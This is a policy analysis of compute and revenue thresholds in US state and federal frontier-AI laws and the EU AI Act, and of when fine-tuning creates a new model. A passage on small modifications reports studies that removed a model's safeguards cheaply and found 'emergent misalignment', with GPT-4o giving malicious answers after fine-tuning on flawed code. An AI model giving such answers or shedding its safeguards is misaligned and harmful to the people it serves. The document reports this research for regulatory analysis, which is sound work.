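The states call a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report on risks from using their own models internally. Illinois will also require them to have an annual independent audit. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

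These lighter duties are weaker than they look because the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers. Those clauses set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

Legislators use revenue floors to spare small companies, but the compute threshold already spares most of them. The Commission's guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assume that training achieves half of it. On those figures,

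10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^11 seconds, or about 56 million chip-hours.

At an illustrative $2 an hour, that comes to about $112 million. Any company that can pay this has substantial backing, even if it has never sold anything. The floor mostly exempts well-funded start-ups and laboratories that keep their models in-house.

New York's bill originally covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, as well as some models made by distillation, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 rewrite dropped both provisions and adopted California's revenue test. This gave companies a single standard in two large states. But a start-up that raised $2 billion and spent half of it on training,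 which the old test would have fully covered, now has only the lighter duties.

The FRONTIER Act uses both measures over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. A "very large" one needs more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion, and must also pay for continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The tests give different results for developers of similar models:

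| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | "Large" in the three states? | "Large" in the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue; $3 billion spent on AI in three years | No | No |
| $30 million revenue a year; $3 billion spent on AI in three years | No | Yes |
| $2 billion revenue a year, mostly from other business; $400 million spent on AI in three years | Yes | No |

The federal test works better for the second developer, which has little income but spends on the scale of a leading laboratory. It still misses the first, because a developer must meet both conditions. Requiring either condition instead of both would cover all three developers.

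The bill's definition of an affiliate may open another gap. State laws include companies that control one another "directly or indirectly", while the bill mentions only control "through an intermediary". If a court read this literally, a rich parent company could place its training in a directly owned subsidiary, and the parent's revenue and spending wouldn't count. This looks like a drafting mistake that a few added words would correct.

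### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold through secondary legislation. California's technology department reviews the state's definitions every year, but only the legislature can amend them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could only raise them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though these would often be a reason to lower them.

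This limit would matter more because the bill would also override state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on new state obligations covering transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, a state that found the threshold too high could not set a lower one for those duties, and the federal official in charge of the threshold could not lower it either.

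## Which computing work should be counted, and whose?

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois list the kinds of training that count towards 10^26 operations, but they don't mention failed runs or the computing a developer uses to generate its own training data. These omissions mattered less a few years ago. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but developers have since come to rely heavily on synthetic data, distillation and extra training in reasoning.

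Three publications offer methods for deciding what to count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from May 2024, gives the agreed view of an industry body formed by large AI companies. The annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines explains how to count for the EU AI Act. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by the researchers Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, isn't tied to any law and mainly aims to stop developers from shrinking their totals.

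### Two ways to estimate the total

Written as a formula, the hardware-based estimate of training compute is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed actually achieved. The architecture-based formula, which starts from the model's design, is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters active on each token and D the number of training tokens. The 6 combines about two operations per parameter for making a prediction, which is all that generating text needs, with about four for working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change.

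Suppose a developer called Cedar trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It uses 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 70 days, at half their peak speed. The two formulas give

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

20,000 × (6.05 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Real estimates seldom agree this closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One source of error in the hardware estimate is utilisation, which typically ranges from 20% to 60% in language-model training. If Cedar had assumed 60%, its hardware estimate would have been 7.2 × 10^25. The architecture formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but the error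 is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

The hardware method covers everything that ran on the developer's own chips, so a developer can't easily leave a stage out. But it can't separate two jobs that share a chip, and it doesn't count work done on other people's chips, such as generating text that the developer buys from another company's model. The architecture method can assign compute to each stage, but it requires details about the model and its data that companies prefer to keep secret. Erben and colleagues want developers to report figures from both methods and regulators to use an average of the two.

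The methods allow different amounts of error. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The European Commission allows an overall margin of 30%, partly because providers have to estimate before training ends, and asks them to document their assumptions. Under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25. Requiring notice whenever the top of the error range passes the threshold would cover such cases, but would also lead to some unnecessary notifications.

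### Three published counts

| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded runs | Leave out | Leave out if they helped only by teaching staff something | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Count, unless the data are public | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | No separate rule | Count | Count |
| Evaluation | No rule | Leave out if purely diagnostic | Count, except tests for risks to society |
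| Safety-only training | No rule | Count | Leave out, with a justification that auditors can check |
| Openly available inputs | No rule | Leave out public synthetic data; count the training behind any weights used | Leave out if others released them free |
| Recalculating results to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Estimates | Errors under 5% | Errors up to 30% | Reasonable estimates, in an itemised report |

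Cedar's final pre-training run is only part of its project. Adding the other work one item at a time gives these totals:

| Work | FLOP | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Discarded runs | 2 × 10^25 | 11.5 × 10^25 |
| Evaluation (10^24) and safety-only training (10^24) | 0.2 × 10^25 | 11.7 × 10^25 |

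Cedar exceeds 10^26 only if its discarded runs are counted. The European Commission's method gives about 9.6 × 10^25 if those runs only taught the staff something. *Practical Principles* gives up to 11.6 × 10^25. The activities named in the state laws total about 8.6 × 10^25, counting the safety training as fine-tuning, so Cedar could plausibly tell California that it hasn't built a frontier model. All of these totals are far above the EU's threshold, so the choice of method would matter there only for a much smaller project.

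### Discarded runs

The Frontier Model Forum does not count the computing work spent on discarded versions of a model, because nothing from them goes explicitly into the final one. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare the lessons from failed experiments to insights from earlier research, which nobody adds to a model's total. *Practical Principles* argues that discarded versions are part of how developers make the final model, because developers repeatedly train, test and retrain, or train several models and keep the best.

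Who is right depends on why the developer discarded the run. If Cedar tried out settings on small models, only what its engineers learned carried over to the final model, and counting that work would burden ordinary research. The work would also be hard to assign to one model, because the same experiments might inform several later ones. If a run failed and Cedar restarted it from a saved copy, the training up to that copy is part of the final model's training and should count. The European Commission's rule does count it, because the rule includes the training behind any weights a model starts from.

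Now suppose Cedar began two versions of its model, compared them after each had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and finished the better one. The comparison directly improved the product. The Commission already accepts this reasoning for synthetic data. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. The annex should apply the same rule to rival versions of a model, but it doesn't. If developers had to count the versions they chose between, but not small experiments, Cedar's total would exceed 10^26 FLOP, and an inspector could check the reason in the training logs.

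### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Most methods and laws count reinforcement learning, but much of its compute can go into generating the model's attempts rather than adjusting the model afterwards. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the adjustments would miss more than 99% of the compute.

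The American laws name reinforcement learning but don't specify whether the computing work spent on the model's attempts counts. The natural reading is that it does, but a developer with a lot at stake could argue otherwise. If four-fifths of Cedar's reinforcement learning compute went into attempts, excluding them would cut its total by 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues propose that, in unclear cases, compute should count if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the current state of that model. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning meet the second condition. Ordinary synthetic data meet neither, because the developer could use the same data to train a different model. They therefore recommend not counting the compute used to generate such data, though they acknowledge that the EU Act's preamble lists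 synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They add that auditors would struggle to tell which parts of a data set a model had written.

That difficulty applies to text gathered from the web, but a developer knows what data it generated itself. Cedar's 10^25 FLOP is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens with a model that has 500 billion active parameters, and a job of that size leaves records. Bought data are harder to trace, so *Practical Principles* suggests estimating the compute used to make them from the market price of compute. At $2 for an hour on an H100 chip running at half speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, so a supplier that charged Cedar less than that probably used less than 10^25 FLOP.

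The European Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may not be able to distinguish such data from other public text. Cedar could therefore publish its own synthetic data and exclude the 10^25 FLOP it used to generate them. Under *Practical Principles*, regulators could still count a resource that the same developer released in the six months or so before starting work on the model. A developer knows which data it generated, so a rule could drop the time limit.

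### One model, several companies

Cedar could do the pre-training itself, have a subsidiary do the reinforcement learning and pay a partner to generate the data. If each company counted only its own computing, none of them would come near 10^26.

When several companies split the computing work on a model, a law can add up their shares by treating the companies as one or by counting all the work that went into the model. *Practical Principles* takes the first approach for formal partners, and New York and Illinois take it for groups acting in concert. The European Commission mostly takes the second.

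Counting by model is the stronger rule because it doesn't require anyone to prove a plan. But a company that receives a partly trained model would need a statement of the compute already used to train it, much as European drug regulators ask for the history of a starting material. Whoever completed the model would add its own compute and report the total. Published weights often come with no such statement. A firm that only adapts someone else's open model needs a separate rule on when its changes make it responsible.

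Merging models makes compute harder to count. Suppose ten partners each train a model with 10^25 FLOP and then combine the ten into one larger model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the combined model counts as 10^26 FLOP, because the provider must include the training behind all the weights it combines. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, giving 10^25. They think combining models reuses existing abilities more than it creates new ones, and they have seen no evidence of anyone exploiting the difference. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way. The tenfold gap gives developers a strong incentive to try, so the sum is the safer default. If the ten models share a common base, the developer should count that base once.

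### Sites and dates

A count by model includes computing done at any data centre, but inspectors may rely on reports from particular sites. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines what companies that rent out computing could tell a regulator. A cloud company can estimate how much compute a customer used without knowing what the customer was doing, and that figure is an upper limit on the compute used by any single job the customer ran there. If Cedar spread its project evenly over three cloud companies, each would record 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a rule requiring them to report customers above 10^26 FLOP would produce no reports.

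President Biden's revoked order had a similar weakness. It required companies to report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. A company with two clusters of 8 × 10^19 each would not have had to report either one, although together, running at half their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

To catch developers who split up computing work to stay under the legal threshold, regulators can set a much lower reporting level for suppliers and require them to identify each customer's owners. Erben and colleagues describe such identity checks, modelled on those that banks use against money laundering. They also note that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help. The checks would reveal less about companies that train models in their own data centres, where no independent supplier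 keeps records.

Developers can evade a compute threshold by splitting training over time only if the count restarts. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed treating a provider's later training of its own model as creating a distinct model once that training used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This would have left room for argument about whether earlier computing work still counted. The Commission dropped the idea from the final guidelines.

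The six-month limit in *Practical Principles* leaves more room for evasion. Cedar could publish its pre-trained weights, wait seven months and then continue training them. Its pre-training would appear to drop out of the count, leaving about 5.6 × 10^25. Few companies would do this, because competitors would get the weights and the company would lose more than half a year. A developer that planned to publish the weights anyway would lose much less.

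### Decentralised training

Training one model in several places is already practical for large companies. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centres, which have fast private connections between them.

Training over the ordinary internet is harder because chips normally exchange updates after every step. Researchers reduce this communication by letting each site train alone for many steps before averaging the results. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with computers on three continents. The architecture formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP for this run, less than a thousandth of 10^26. At the end of 2025, the largest public runs of this type were still roughly a thousand times smaller than the largest conventional ones. A frontier run in 2026 could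 therefore realistically be split only between a few large, well-connected data centres, which need not all belong to the same company.

Other stages are easier to spread out. Computers that generate attempts for reinforcement learning need only an occasional fresh copy of the model, and in 2025 Prime Intellect ran this stage on machines that volunteers contributed. Computers that generate synthetic data don't need to communicate with each other. The state laws are thus least clear about the work that is easiest to move elsewhere.

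If thousands of volunteers train a model together, no individual contributes enough computing work to justify a legal duty. The organiser designs the run, combines the updates and publishes the result, and so is the obvious person to hold responsible for all of the work. If a run has no clear organiser, rules about acting in concert might apply, but a regulator could struggle to find anyone to enforce them against.

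### The case against counting widely

Critics of counting computing work broadly object to the paperwork. The AI company Cohere warns in *The Limits of Thresholds* that compute thresholds could draw safety staff away from present-day risks, and asks policymakers to define more clearly how to measure FLOP. Detailed records can also be a burden. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of logs for every chip.

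The same study proposes letting developers skip detailed tracking of work that together makes up less than 20% of the total. This exemption would cancel the effect of a wide count. Cedar's discarded runs, evaluation and safety training make up 19% of its 11.7 × 10^25 total, and without them the total falls back to 9.5 × 10^25. A fixed allowance for untracked work would be better. Cedar could track only pre-training and reinforcement learning and add, say, 25% for everything else, which gives 1.06 × 10^26. If it thought its real total was lower, it could itemise the work to prove it.

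Another objection is that counting safety work discourages it. *Practical Principles* would therefore leave out activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues oppose any such exclusion because safety training often also makes a model more capable, and developers can't cleanly separate the two effects. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

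Cedar's safety-only training is less than 1% of its total, so the incentive matters only to a developer already near the threshold. An exclusion capped at 1% or 2% would protect that developer and give others little reason to relabel ordinary training as safety work. Evaluation accounts for an equally small share, so a regulator would lose almost nothing by excluding it entirely, and would avoid penalising a company for testing its model thoroughly.

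The objection about auditing is the hardest to answer. If Cedar reported 8.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 11.7 × 10^25, the factor of 1.38 between them would be about the normal gap between the hardware and architecture estimates, so an inspector who compared them would see nothing odd. Erben and colleagues would treat only a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as implausible. Itemised reports help because, to under-report, staff must put a specific false statement in writing, which a whistleblower or an invoice can contradict. *Practical Principles* also proposes a separate threshold for cost, partly because regulators can check payments to outside suppliers even when nobody knows how much compute the suppliers used.

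How precisely a regulator needs to count compute depends on what happens at the threshold. An earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argues that thresholds should be used to identify potentially risky models for closer scrutiny. A rough count is good enough for that in the EU, where a provider can contest the result. It suits the American laws less well because they make no exceptions on either side of the threshold.

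Counting more of the computing work also effectively lowers the threshold. For a developer with Cedar's mix of work, counting all of it instead of only final pre-training has the same effect as cutting the threshold from 10^26 to about 5.1 × 10^25. To keep covering the same models, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold at the same time. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, though their reason was that 10^25 covers too many older models for officials to examine.

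## When does fine-tuning make a new model?

When a company downloads a published model and trains it further, lawmakers have to decide whether the result is still the original developer's model or has become the company's own. Most companies that do this train very little. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% as much as pre-training. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Regulators could not supervise them all, so lawmakers want a test that exempts nearly every modification but still covers the few that matter.

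### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act's preamble acknowledges that developers may modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much modification that takes. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission answered that a downstream developer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses compute. The downstream developer normally becomes a provider if

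compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original.

If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a firm can add up to 2 × 10^24 without becoming a provider. The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more compute on a bigger model, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones. In the architecture formula, 6 × P × D, the number of parameters P usually stays the same during fine-tuning, so the test mostly depends on D, the number of training tokens. A firm that modifies a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 5 trillion of its own to become a provider.

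Many developers never publish their training compute. If a downstream developer can't find or estimate the figure, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For an original model that poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other model it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission treats 10^23 as the usual minimum for a general-purpose model. This second threshold is very strict. A firm that adds 10^24 FLOP to the model above uses half of what the one-third rule allows, but if it couldn't find or estimate the original's compute, the same work would be about 30 times the threshold. Original developers can spare their users this problem by publishing their training compute.

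A new provider's duties usually cover only its own modification. It must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A firm outside the EU may also have to appoint a representative there. The European Commission says in its FAQ that limiting the duties in this way supports innovation. If the original model already posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The new provider must then also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Commission justifies this by saying that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large modification.

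Hardly any modifications have met the test. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that when the Commission consulted on a draft in spring 2025, its AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to bring systemic-risk duties. In the final guidelines, the Commission also expects few modifications to meet the test for now, and it describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### Why the rule leaves out the original provider

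The one-third rule applies only to downstream developers. A provider's own later training never creates a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines.

The two cases differ because the original provider already has duties that last as long as the model does. It must keep its documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, continue assessing the risks. Declaring a later version "new" would add little to those duties and could restart the compute count. A downstream developer starts with no duties as a model provider, so the law needs to define when those duties begin.

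It isn't always clear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's programming interface, the customer chooses the data, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would favor treating the developer as the modifier. A developer might also let a friendly company do the last part of the training so that the extra compute didn't count towards the developer's total. The Commission could combine the two companies' compute only if it showed that the second company acted on the developer's behalf.

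### Other places to draw the line

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set fixed thresholds for when fine-tuning makes a new model. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have made a new covered model. A smaller modification would have produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that its derivatives didn't enable catastrophic harm. Someone would therefore have been responsible for a covered model however much another company changed it.

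The weakness of the fine-tuning clause was that it applied only if the original model was already covered. The clause would not have applied to Birch, the hypothetical company whose training took Alder's model past 10^26 operations, even though Birch used half as many operations as Alder.

The difference between a fixed threshold and a proportional one also grows as models get larger. SB 1047's figure is 30% of the training compute for an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, close to the Commission's third, but only 3% for one trained with 10^27. Under the EU rule, a firm could spend 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP on modifying that larger model before it became a provider. That is more than three times California's compute threshold for a frontier model, and it would cost roughly $370 million at $2 per chip-hour.

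Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower share, 15%, and derive it from a measurement. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining", so they looked for the smallest increase in compute that reliably makes a model better. Their starting point is the 2022 Chinchilla study from the AI company DeepMind, which measured how a model's error on unseen text (its test loss) falls as training compute rises. In the formula they use,

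new loss ÷ old loss = (new compute ÷ old compute)^(−0.15).

They estimate that test loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they require a fall of 2% to be 95% confident that the model has really improved. Putting 0.98 on the left and solving for compute gives

new compute ÷ old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

which is 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%. On the same formula, the Commission's extra third corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4.2%. Pistillo and Villalobos use their figure for a different purpose, however. Once fine-tuning passes 15% of the original compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate", it counts towards the legal threshold for the whole model. Below 15%, it doesn't count at all.

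The derivation assumes that developers make models bigger as they add data. Fine-tuning leaves model size fixed, so 15% more compute will probably bring less than a 2% improvement. The derivation also assumes that the new training data is more of the same general text, and that the smallest change a statistician can detect is the smallest one a regulator should care about. I think this last assumption is the weakest, because test loss is an average over ordinary writing. A model could learn one dangerous skill, or stop refusing dangerous requests, while its average loss barely changed. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that there may be exceptions, and mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

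The FRONTIER Act sets no numerical threshold for when a modified model counts as new. The U.S. House of Representatives text would require a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report whenever it deploys a model with a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write detailed criteria, and large developers would also have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Because the definition is about deployment, a company that trained its model much further but kept selling it the same way could argue that it had made no substantial modification. The reporting duty would also miss most downstream firms, because it applies only to frontier developers.

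The EU AI Act uses the same phrase for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. There it means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's intended purpose. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out that this definition doesn't work well for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. The exception for planned changes resembles the protocols that drug makers agree with the FDA in advance, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that could set limits beforehand on what further training will do to a model, and they doubt that one will arrive soon.

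### Small modifications with large effects

A compute test works only if modifications that use little compute have small effects, and recent experience suggests that they can have large ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had made it mainly by applying reinforcement learning to its earlier model, V3. By the company's own figures, V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours and turning it into R1 took about 147,000, or 5% as much, leaving out earlier experiments. Because V3's weights were public, another firm with enough skill could have turned it into a model like R1.

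Safety training is even easier to change. Williams and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers cheaply weakened or removed a model's safeguards. In one, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got a commercial OpenAI model to comply with many harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than a dollar. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also have broad, unintended effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. It did so about 20% of the time on questions chosen to show the effect, and less often on a wider set. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg cite this "emergent misalignment" as the reason regulators can't assume that training on a small data set is harmless.

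The table applies the two shares to these cases, as if an outside firm had done the work each time. It also includes the last round of fine-tuning on the largest K2-Horizon model.

| Modification | Share of the original's compute | Above 15%? | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's training of another company's model | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 | About 5% | No | No |
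| K2-Horizon's last fine-tuning | About 2% | No | No |
| 6,000 examples of flawed code | Far below 0.001% | No | No |

Lowering the share would help with only some of these cases. A limit of 5% would cover work on the scale of R1, and hobbyists still could not afford enough compute to reach it. No workable limit would cover the 6,000 examples, because any figure that low would also cover most of the 80,000 Llama variants. Some methods need almost no compute. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) gives the examples of editing particular facts stored in a model and steering its internal activity while it runs. Compute is a reasonable sign that a firm has made a model more capable in general, but it does not show whether the firm has made the model less safe.

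### Testing behaviour instead of counting compute

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring the change itself. Testers would score the original and modified models on four broad cognitive abilities and add up the differences. If the original scored 3, 2, 4 and 3 and the modified version scored 3.5, 2, 4.5 and 3, the distance would be 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set the distance at which a model counts as new, which they regard as a policy choice for a regulator to make.

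Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure to comparing the two models' answers question by question, because broad abilities are what make a model general-purpose. This preference is doubtful for safety purposes, since a model that has learned one dangerous skill, or stopped refusing harmful requests, could have nearly the same broad scores as before. They accept that a model's tendencies, and so its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to later work.

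Their study also proposes a way to check compute rules. Researchers would fine-tune each of several models by different amounts and measure how well the compute used predicts the change in abilities. If it predicted the change well, regulators could use the results to set the compute limit. The Commission justified its one-third figure by the effects it expects such a modification to have, and the guidelines cite no experiment of this kind.

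Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule and add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. A firm below one third would assess what could go wrong because of its modification, using an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are. If the firm found a major new risk, it would become a provider anyway. For example, a firm that connects a model to its ordinary archive would normally have no new duties, but one that connects a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might, even though neither firm does any training.

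Consequence scanning covers the cases that compute misses. Its weakness is that firms judge their own work and take on duties if they find a problem. American biologists similarly state whether their own proposals fall under the gain-of-function rules, and the government audits some of the negative answers. Consequence scanning would need similar audits, but far more firms are involved.

### Three firms in a row

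So far each example has had a single modifier. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and publishes the weights. Three unrelated firms then train it further in turn, each starting from the previous version and publishing its own.

| | Compute added | Share of the model it started from | Total behind the model |
|---|---|---|---|
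| Original developer | 9 × 10^24 | – | 9 × 10^24 |
| First firm | 2.7 × 10^24 | 30% | 1.17 × 10^25 |
| Second firm | 2.7 × 10^24 | 23% | 1.44 × 10^25 |
| Third firm | 2.7 × 10^24 | 19% | 1.71 × 10^25 |

One third of the original model's compute is 3 × 10^24. Each firm uses less than that, and is even further below a third of the compute used for the version it downloaded, so normally none of them becomes a provider.

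The first firm's version already passes the threshold. The Commission counts the training behind inherited weights, so this version stands at 1.17 × 10^25 and the Commission would presume that it has high-impact capabilities. But the systemic-risk duties apply only to a model's provider. The first firm doesn't count as a provider, and the original developer isn't responsible for work that someone else did independently. The guidelines have no rule for adding up modifications by different firms, so the second and third firms don't take on the duties either. The final model has 90% more compute behind it than the original, and nobody has to assess its risks. California's law leaves the same gap when two companies share the training of a frontier model.

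A small change in the numbers reverses the result. If the first firm had used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 34% of the original model's training compute, it would have become the provider of a model trained with a total of 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP and would have had to notify the Commission.

The one-third threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that one of the firms had significantly changed the model and was therefore its provider. But it would first have to learn about the chain, and none of the three firms has a duty to report anything. With proof that the firms had arranged the work with the original developer, the Commission could treat all of it as done on the developer's behalf. Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system becomes that system's provider. Hacker and Holweg suggest applying the same rule to models, but concede that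 a company could avoid it by choosing an invented name that doesn't refer to itself.

According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft guidelines contained a clause that would have caught the first firm. Under it, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. They welcomed the clause because it would have stopped companies from escaping the rules by dividing development between them. The final version omits it. On its own, the clause had a flaw, since a student who added 2 × 10^22 FLOP to a model at 9.99 × 10^24 would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model.

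A better rule would add up all the modifications made since the last version that had a provider, and the firm that took the total past one third would be responsible. In the example, that is the second firm, because the first two together added 5.4 × 10^24, or 60% of the original. A minimum contribution of, say, 5% would protect the student. Pistillo and Villalobos already count fine-tuning in the aggregate, and the distances that Pacchiardi and colleagues measure also add up from one version to the next, as long as later changes don't reverse earlier ones.

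Any such rule needs a record of earlier modifications, and the first firm currently has no duty to keep one. The public database of models and modifications that Hacker and Holweg propose would help, as would the Commission's strict fallback figure. If a firm that couldn't establish a model's history faced a limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it would have good reason to start only from models with proper records.

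### Who should have the duties?

Williams and colleagues set out three choices for policymakers, who can put duties on downstream developers, on the original (upstream) developer, or on neither.

The case for placing duties on downstream developers is that they know what they changed, while the original developer can't predict or prevent every modification. Policymakers could limit these duties to developers likely to raise risks to an unacceptable level, and require them to test for new dangerous abilities or report incidents. But downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations and are spread around the world, and many don't know enough about the underlying model to judge its risks. Rules would also burden the smallest developers most.

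Upstream developers are few and mostly well funded. Hacker and Holweg also argue on economic grounds that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and that it costs less for one developer to act at the source than for a thousand to act separately. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own interface can check customers' data and refuse some requests, although Williams and colleagues cite research showing that customers can get harmful training past such checks. The FRONTIER Act already has a duty of this type. It counts enabling a new fine-tuning capability as a substantial modification, so a frontier developer that did this would have to publish a report if the change called for a new risk assessment.

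A developer can't supervise how others modify a model once it has published the weights, but it can test beforehand what they could make of it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the level the company classes as high risk. The exercise shows that testing for the worst modification is practical, although OpenAI was judging its own product and outsiders may find better methods later. Such testing also fits the evidence on safety training. If anyone can remove a model's safeguards for a few dollars, a developer that releases the model is also releasing the version without them.

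Williams and colleagues warn that upstream duties may lead developers to restrict modifications too much, which would hurt the many people who adapt models for useful purposes. The regulator may also be unable to act against a downstream firm when the upstream safeguards fail, and an upstream developer may be out of its reach. The Commission has partly addressed this last problem. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider, even if it hasn't modified the model.

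The third choice is to clarify how liability law applies to downstream developers and publish voluntary guidance, without adding new regulation. This keeps the rules narrow. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model already becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised rules on defective products, so it could have to pay for harm caused by a defect. Liability gives a large company with assets a reason to be careful, but it does much less to deter an anonymous group that publishes a modified model and has nothing to lose. Courts also act only after the harm has occurred.

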